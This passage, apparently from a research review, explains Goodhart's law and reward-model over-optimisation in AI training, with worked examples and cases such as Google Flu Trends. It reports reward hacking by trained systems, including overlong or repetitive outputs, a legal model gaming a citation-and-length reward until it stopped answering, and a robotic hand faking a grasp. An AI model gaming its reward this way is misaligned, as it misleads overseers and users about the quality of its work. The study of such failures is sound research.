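Smith and Winkler's correction shrinks an estimate by this same fraction when the prior mean is 0. Options with a measure above 10 have an average goal of about 8.4, because their average measure is a little more than 10. The average goal continues to rise with the threshold, but the correlation between the measure and the goal falls from 0.89 across all options to about 0.37 among those above 10. Someone who checked the correlation only among the top options might conclude that the measure had stopped working, even though stricter selection would still give better results.

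### A measure that is almost perfect

Heavy-tailed errors can ruin a measure that appears excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, combined with an error that follows a power law. As an example of this kind, suppose that the error is never less than 0.01 and that the probability of its exceeding x is (0.01/x)^2.5. Only about one error in 300 is larger than 0.1, and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.999. The results of stricter selection are:

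| Threshold | Share of options selected | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 66,000 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1 in 4 million | 0.55 |

As the threshold rises further, the average goal approaches 0.5, the average from choosing at random. Since no goal exceeds 1, an option with a measure of 5 must have an error of at least 4, and a bad option is almost as likely as a good one to have an error that large.

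Among the selected options, a higher measure tends to go with a lower goal. In this example, a power-law error that exceeds a value x does so by x/1.5 on average. To pass a threshold of 2, an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2, so its measure will average 2 + 2/1.5, or about 3.3. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 1, so its measure will average 2 + 1/1.5, or about 2.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart because the correlation is negative. By the later definitions of Majka and El-Mhamdi, it is only weak Goodhart, because the average goal ends at 0.5 rather than at its minimum of 0.

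El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective people should be when errors are heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all options, they should not select a smaller share than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For a correlation of 0.9 this is about half of the options, and for 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example above the rule gives about 5%, while the average goal peaks at about the top 1.5%, so the rule is somewhat cautious there. It would be far too cautious for errors that follow a bell curve. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate for that case, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until roughly the top option in 50 billion. One can therefore infer very little from the correlation alone about how hard a measure can safely be pushed.

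Even when the error and the goal both have heavy tails, the harm may start only under very strong optimisation. In one simulation, where the error had a much heavier tail than the goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal turned negative only at about the top one in four million options.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the same problem in AI training. Developers often train a system to score highly on a model of human preferences, while penalising it for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the score are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the true result arbitrarily good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some behaviours get arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than those of the original system. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

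The outcome called "catastrophic" is only a return to the starting point. As long as the error is independent of the goal, stricter selection can waste effort but cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. A better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the full set.

### Errors that depend on the goal

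The assumption that errors are independent is hard to defend for many real measures, which tend to be accurate in familiar cases and wrong in particular kinds of unfamiliar ones. Smiling faces are usually a good sign that people are happy. But in a world with far more pictures of faces than people, we would learn almost nothing about happiness by counting smiling faces, and the errors would not resemble random noise.

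When the error can depend on the goal, even a light-tailed error can limit how far optimisation raises the goal. Suppose the goal and the error follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If they are independent, the average goal of the selected options rises by about 0.2 for each unit increase in the threshold, without limit. If the measure is then made exact for every option with a goal above 1 or below −1, and the other errors stay the same, that average levels off at 1. An option that measures 10 must now have either a goal of 10, which is 10 standard deviations above the mean, or a goal between −1 and 1 and an error of at least 9. The second is far more likely, because an error of 9 is only 4.5 standard deviations. Options with goals above 1 rarely pass a high threshold now that the measure no longer overestimates any of them.

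Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the average goal falls to its minimum as selection on the measure gets stricter. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with lower goals tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors. In one version, options with a measure above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025, which is much worse than choosing at random. The average goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This is because large errors are then rarer, and an option needs an even lower goal to produce one.

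The damage may have no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the average goal of the selected options falls towards minus infinity as the threshold rises. The example is worrying because, for every value of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same small variance. An auditor who checked the measure for bias and typical error size separately among good, middling and bad options would find nothing wrong, because the worst options differ only in how often they have extremely large errors.

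El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less abstract case, a system that recommends content to a user. The user has an underlying preference but gradually comes to want whatever the system has been showing. The test used to choose a system underestimated how easily this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, and the highest true satisfaction score was 56,539. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of 986. They do not treat so simple a simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates how a system that changes its users can cause large errors that a test on unchanging users would miss.

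### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail because of what it omits, even if it is exact about everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value. An optimiser gradually changes the world to maximise a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

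Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one further and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. This happens even if the proxy doesn't reward lowering the omitted attributes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total value of 18.8. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the proxy keeps increasing, but the total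 value rises only until it reaches 20, with every attribute at 5. The total then falls, ending at 14.1 if diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

Optimising a proxy harder starts to make the real result worse when the attributes in the proxy stop being the best use of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. At the start, revenue and engagement have about twice the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so it is worth shifting resources to revenue and engagement. When each is at 5, the sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes is safe to optimise within some neighbourhood of the starting state, as long as the optimiser does not waste resources. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how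 quickly the sensitivities change.

They also prove the much stronger result that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce the true value to or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The requirement is met, for example, under certain technical conditions when every attribute becomes less and less worth the resources it takes as people get more of it.

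### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition does not explain when proxies fail. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two things of value, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, the true value is x + y, and resources limit them to combinations with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best combination is about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimiser therefore maximises happiness alone, it ends with no beauty and happiness of log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which is also the total value.

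Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Starting from 3 of each, the value falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. If the optimiser starts from 3 of each and gives up beauty only when it has to, the stages are:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Most of the damage comes from the last small gains in the proxy. Raising happiness from 4 to 4.25, a gain of about 6%, reduces the total value by almost 30%. If beauty could become negative, the trade would be much worse, because beauty could fall without limit while happiness never rose above 4.32. This is how unlimited harm arises in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

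Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, it applies only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and perhaps none can. In the example, beauty cannot fall below zero, and someone who started with 2 of each ends up better off. Second, the theorem's condition rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Someone could convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of combinations. The condition would then fail, but maximising happiness would still lead to the same poor result.

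Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach a best state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but it satisfies Actual Balance only from 3 of each, because 4.25 is less than that starting point's value of 6 but more than the other's value of 4.

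These conditions improve on the one they replace because they depend only on which states are better than which. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given that the optimiser ends with every omitted attribute at its minimum, Actual Balance amounts to assuming that such an ending is worse than the present. It is useful mainly because it gives people a question they can often answer. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for every one of them being as insignificant as possible. If not, optimising the count hard enough will do harm.

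Neth acknowledges that "eventually" is a limitation. The theorems describe where optimisation ends, and it may never get that far. The models also assume that once all resources are in use, more of one good always means less of another. Resources are less strictly limited in practice. For example, a website that improved the quality of engagement might also improve the well-being of its community.

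### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results like these that nobody can determine in advance where optimising a general-purpose AI system will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully express what they want as a mathematical objective, and that training does not produce a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, so there is always a gap between what the developers want and what the system does. In their view, whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on how the tail of this gap compares with the tail of the goal, and nobody can know these tails because the goal has no mathematical expression. They regard the strong Goodhart effect as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

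This is partly convincing. In all the examples above, finding the breaking point required knowing the true objective, because the proxy keeps rising both before and after the peak. Ordinary testing also doesn't help much when the harm comes from rare errors. In the example with the nearly perfect measure, every option that scored above 1.5 had an error of at least 0.5. Only about one option in 18,000 has an error that large, so a thousand random tests would probably include none, and testers could easily mistake a heavy tail for a light one.

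But for many purposes people can tell a better outcome from a worse one case by case, even when they cannot write down the goal. The farmer could not write down the formula for yield but could weigh the harvest at a dose of 4, then 5, then 6. Enough such judgements near the top of the measure's range would give evidence about the tail. In a similar test, Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme values of the learned scores used to train language models. The results were consistent with light-tailed errors, although they warn that scores from other sources may behave differently. The tails can therefore be investigated to some extent, though such evidence can be wrong, especially if the errors depend on the goal.

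The claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default has less support. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs about tails cover only specific families of distributions. Some of these families lead to strong Goodhart and others to benign or no Goodhart, and no one has shown which are typical of AI training. The theorem on omitted attributes is a better argument for their view, because any measure of human preferences probably leaves something out. But the theorem describes only where optimisation ends up, so it doesn't show that a given amount of optimisation has already passed the point where the real result peaks.

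In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an optimiser that maximises a fixed proxy for how desirable outcomes are. They show that if the desirability of one outcome reveals nothing about that of another, and any particular outcome is rarely attainable, the proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about the true objective to be safe for a sufficiently capable optimiser to maximise. They extend this result to outcomes that fall into groups whose members are equally desirable, but people who judge outcomes usually generalise much more freely than this grouping allows.

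Marklund and colleagues also prove Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy may contain about the true objective, some proxy within that limit does better than acting without information if it is optimised by some intermediate amount. The law requires that, among the policies that look best without information, some turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but gives no way to find it. The law also does not apply to every proxy, so people who already have a particular measure cannot conclude that optimising it a little would help.

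It can therefore be reasonable to limit optimisation without knowing at what point more of it makes the real result worse, but the argument by Maier and colleagues does not provide a way to choose the limit. The limit may be so low that it gives up much of the benefit, or so high that it is still past that point.

People could also increase the pressure gradually and stop when results get worse, provided they notice the decline in time. Neth points out that this may be difficult because the harm may be delayed or affect things that nobody measures, and a decline may have some other cause. A farmer can usually see the harm after one harvest and apply less the following year. But a recommendation system may change its users' preferences over several years, and by then going back to the old settings would not necessarily restore the original preferences.

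## What happens when a search is run against a learned model?

A model's error rate is an average over some mix of cases, and searching for the highest score changes the mix. Suppose that a language model writes answers to a question and a second model scores them. The second model scores 99% of the answers correctly, but it wrongly rates the other 1% above everything else. Someone who draws one answer at random has a 1% chance of getting an overrated one. If they draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling, the chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

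| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A tester who checked 1,000 random answers would find about ten errors and report an accuracy of 99%. That figure is right for random answers, but a user who keeps the answer the model rates highest out of 100 will usually get an overrated one. Making the errors rarer only means that it takes a longer search to find one. If one answer in a million is overrated, a search through a million answers has a 63% chance of finding one.

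The direction of the errors matters too. If the model had rated the same 1% of answers below all the others, its error rate would be the same, but the highest-rated of 100 answers would almost never be one of these misrated answers.

Developers who train language models on such scores call the scoring model a reward model, and they usually train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers tested the reward model on answers from the original language model, but after many steps the answers can be very different from the ones used in that test.

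### How low an error is low enough?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low test error guarantees a good result. They measure regret on a scale from 0, for the best possible behaviour, to 1, for the worst. Their two main results seem at first to conflict:

- If the test data include every possible case, some level of expected error is low enough to guarantee that a system optimised on the learned reward has low regret.
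- For any fixed level of expected error above zero, there are realistic mixes of test data for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to large regret.

The two are compatible because the error level that guarantees safety depends on the mix. An example adapted from theirs shows how. A chatbot receives a request for help with building a bomb, and the developers want it to refuse. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including absurd ones, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the reward model has learned these scores:

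| Answer | Share of test data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, ordinary style | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, rare style | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The expected error is only 0.001 × 1.1, or 0.0011. But a chatbot that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer in the rare style, so its regret is 1.

A low enough error would have prevented this. To rank the rare style level with refusal, a reward model must be wrong by a total of at least 1 on the two. This adds least to the expected error when the mistake is all on the rare style, where an error of 1 adds 0.001. Any reward model with an expected error below 0.001 therefore leads to refusal. If the rare style made up only a millionth of the test data, the expected error would have to be below a millionth. The permitted error in the general theorem is also proportional to the share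 of the rarest case, and Fluri and colleagues prove that their limit can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

Few developers could meet such a standard, or even check whether a model meets it. To establish with 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million random tests without a mistake. Collecting a better mix of data may not help. If there are more than 1,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up less than 0.1% of any data set, so no mix makes an expected error of 0.001 safe.

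The usual penalty for departing from the original behaviour does not rule out such failures either. Developers measure the departure by the KL divergence. To compute it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new system is to give an answer than the original was, and average this over the new system's answers. If the new system always gives an answer that the original gave once in a million times, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. Suppose the developers subtract this divergence from the reward, and the reward model mistakenly scores a harmful answer this rare 20 points above all others. The optimal system then gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Yet the mistake adds only about 0.00002 to the reward model's expected error, because the original system hardly ever produced the answer. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty gives no guarantee whenever, for every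 prompt, there is some bad answer that the original system is sufficiently unlikely to give.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. In an online summary of the paper, its first author, Lukas Fluri, points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many real failures have this cause. Experiments are needed to find out how often and how soon a search goes wrong.

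### Over-optimisation curves

In the classic experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

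The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches over up to 60,000.

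Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.1, so that the true score is d(1 − 0.1d). The score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches 0 at d = 10, where the gain from optimisation is gone. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n and grows very slowly with n. The best of 100 answers is at a distance of 1.9, and reaching the peak at 5 would take about 200 billion answers. With β at 0.2, the peak would come at a distance of 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, so a modest improvement in a proxy can allow a far larger search before the true score starts to fall.

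Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their gold scores peaked higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Making the optimised language model larger had little effect on where the peak came. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

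They also found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the optimisation earlier. At any given distance from the original system, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent errors that follow a bell curve could not have caused the fall.

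The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### More data and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and someone learns about quality only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The average improvement over the original system is then at most

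σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term limits how far the search can go. The other term limits how much the data can reveal: M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing distinguishes the rest. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), searching further cannot raise the limit.

More data helps only a little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

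Aouad and colleagues then repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they searched among up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached during the search. A constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the broader finding that each further gain requires many times more data. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the improvement and does not predict how far the true score falls when someone searches too hard.

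Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that choosing the reward model with the best test accuracy can backfire. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. The judges learned from the verdicts of a gold judge with 32 billion parameters, which had learned from readers' votes on Reddit.

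On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges of the same size did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge trained a better writer, as rated by the gold judge, and in five of the eight the difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more than twice as much of their peak rating by the end of training as writers trained by verdict-only judges. In a related test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

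The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Accuracy still seemed to matter, since judges trained for the task reached much higher peaks than untrained ones, and larger judges generally did better than smaller ones. But between two good judges, a difference of a few points on a fixed test poorly predicted which would hold up better under optimisation.

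### What over-optimised systems produce

Reward hacking means raising a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Gao and colleagues report one form of it from OpenAI's other work on following instructions, where optimised systems gave very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. The stories in Raychev's experiment became repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise a writer for opening every story the same way.

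Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced a more extreme case on purpose. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
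| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90% | 10.9% |
| Correct | 50% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer. There is little sign that it became worse at law. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, though the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. The instructions asked for the yes or no at the end, and the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments). The reward for length continued beyond that limit, so responses grew until there was often no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of space.

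The reward in this study was a formula that the researchers wrote, so the failure did not come from applying a learned model to unfamiliar cases. The formula never included correctness, which may be why accuracy had no period of improvement like the one in Gao's curves. Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect responses that only looked lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, so after training it was close to its maximum for nearly every response and could no longer separate good ones from bad. A monitor built from the same features as the reward is likely to fail when the reward does.

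### Combining several reward models

If overestimates are partly due to chance, several reward models are unlikely all to overrate the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, starting each from a different random state, and compared three ways of combining their scores. The differences are visible with two invented answers:

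| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Answer B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One model's enthusiasm is enough for A to win on the mean. The other two rules choose B, because they penalise disagreement.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. In searches over up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, with or without the reversed labels. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were reversed. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold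 score.

An ensemble can catch an error only if its members disagree about it. All five reward models came from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same comparisons, so they could all share a mistaken preference, such as one for long answers. The twenty networks trained on the simulated chemical plant agreed closely, yet some gave costly advice. The results of Coste and colleagues suggest that much of the over-optimisation in their experiment came from errors the models did not share, but this may not be true elsewhere.

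### When to stop

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to determine when to stop optimising, before the true reward starts to fall. They worked with small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. This percentage depends on how they chose the proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

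Their explanation is geometric. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads to each action in each situation. These points fill a region with flat sides. Within it, the true reward and the proxy each increase steadily in a fixed direction, and the angle between those directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

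In a simplified version with two dimensions, let the proxy be x and the true reward x + y, so the directions that raise them fastest are 45° apart. The possible policies satisfy 2x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3, and the optimiser starts at x = 0, y = 0. It always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so at first it increases x alone. When x reaches 2, the true reward has risen from 0 to 2, and the optimiser has reached the boundary 2x + y = 4. To increase x further, it has to lower y by twice as much. At x = 3 and y = −2, the proxy is at its maximum and the true reward has fallen to 1.

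The stopping rule relies on the proxy rising more slowly each time the optimiser has to turn along a side. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in open space. In the example, the gain is 1 in open space and 0.45 along the side, and sin 45° is 0.71, so the rule stops the optimiser at x = 2, where the true reward peaks. If y had fallen only half as fast as x rose along the side, the gain there would have been 0.89, so the optimiser would have continued and the true reward would have kept rising.

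The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments. But it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might decrease, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the user assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could estimate the angle by judging the true reward directly, so the rule still needs some evidence about the true reward.

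Caution can do more harm than over-optimisation would. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of penalty for departing from the original writer, and the weakest produced the best stories according to the gold judge. The stronger penalties in that experiment limited useful improvement.

### Controlling an oil well

Engineers run similar searches when a full simulation is too slow. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026) looked for the way to vary the pressure in an oil well over time that would extract the most oil. Low pressure draws oil out faster, but it lets the surrounding rock close up, which reduces later production. Simulating one pressure schedule took 5 to 18 minutes, and an optimiser needed about 500 simulations. Valiyev and colleagues trained a neural network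 to predict production, typically from 50 to 150 simulations, and had the optimiser search for the schedule with the highest prediction. The search took a minute or two instead of one to two days.

They then ran the full simulation on the schedules where the searches started and on those where they ended. The network's errors depended on how they had chosen the schedules for its training:

| Training schedules | Error at the start of the search | Error at the end |
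|---|---|---|
| Steady decline with random variation | about 1–3% | over 5% |
| Pressure never increases | about 2–5% | over 5% |
| Mixture designed to resemble schedules the optimiser would visit | under 2% | under 5% |

With the first two kinds of training data, the error was larger at the end of the search than at the start. The error was lower with the designed mixture, even though the network was no more complex. The largest discrepancies came from schedules near the edge of the training data and from searches that settled on a different local peak.

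The harm was small in this case, with production under the network's schedules mostly within a few percent of what the optimiser achieved with the full simulation. The simulated chemical plant lost far more with networks that were about as accurate, but its profit margin was thin. The oil study measured total production, in which a 5% error remains roughly a 5% error. Both sets of schedules were tested in a simulator rather than on a real well, so any errors in its model of the rock would affect both.

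### Is a gold model a fair substitute for people?

Experiments with gold models have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation relied on gold models, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide a score throughout training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies their use by comparing a small proxy that imitates a large gold model to a large proxy that imitates people, whose preferences are even more complicated.

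The substitution is entirely fair for one purpose, which is showing that local success can fail to carry over. The gold score is by definition the true objective in these experiments, whether or not it reflects good taste. The proxies learned to predict it and did so better than chance on comparisons they had not seen, but they then led the search to answers with lower gold scores.

The curves are a less reliable guide to how far developers can optimise before people notice a decline. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If a gold model and its proxies both give high scores to confident-sounding nonsense, for example, the gold score will not fall when the search finds it, and the experiment will understate the problem. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's.

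A gold model is also a learned model, so it too can be wrong about unusual answers. Raychev's gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but nobody knows how well it would match readers' opinions of the stories the optimised writers produced. Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare stories in two of their eight settings. If their ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the gold judge would have preferred the writer trained by the verdict-only judge in about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. The second judge preferred that writer in 17 of 40 comparisons and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The writer's advantage may therefore be partly specific to the gold judge.

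Using people instead of a gold model would solve only part of the problem, because people can also prefer an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an OpenAI example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

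## How has this inference failed in science, medicine, finance and policy?

Researchers decide what counts as the truth in experiments with gold models, but in the cases below the truth came from clinics, weather records, markets and schools, and it often surprised the people who relied on the models. These cases are well known largely because something went wrong, so they can show how the inference from local success fails but not how often. Several are also less clear-cut than their reputations suggest.

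### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), give the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and they appear one to two weeks late. Google compared 50 million common search terms with these figures and built a model from the 45 that matched best. *Social media*, a review of ways to track outbreaks, repeats the early claim that the model was 97% accurate. That number comes from a correlation of 0.97 with the official rates in weeks Google had not used to fit the model, so the model had passed a proper held-out test.

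In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and the model missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the official rates fell to 0.29 that summer. Google rebuilt the model using data from the start of the pandemic. From August 2011 the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 it put the share of visits for flu at more than double the official figure. It also placed that winter's peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

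The 2009 failure fairly clearly came from how Google chose its search terms. It had only 1,152 data points for choosing among 50 million terms, so many were bound to match the flu data by chance, much as the best of many backtested trading rules looks good by luck. Others matched because they were seasonal. The engineers removed terms about high-school basketball, which Americans play in the flu season, but less obvious seasonal terms probably remained. The model therefore partly detected winter rather than flu, and testing it on held-out weeks could not reveal this because flu had come in winter in those weeks too.

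The reason the second version ran high is less clear. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause than alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu in the winter of 2012–13 but can hardly explain two years of overestimates. In June 2011 the search engine began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu itself had not increased. The timing fits, but Google never published its 45 terms, so outsiders could not test this explanation.

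Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the model's bad reputation is mostly undeserved. Critics had compared it with the final official figures, which take weeks to settle because some clinics report late. Public health officials have to act on the first published figures, which contain errors of their own. Measured against the final figures, the mean squared errors were:

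| Flu season | Google Flu Trends | First official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 2010–11 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2011–12 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2012–13 | 5.85 | 0.18 |
| 2013–14 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
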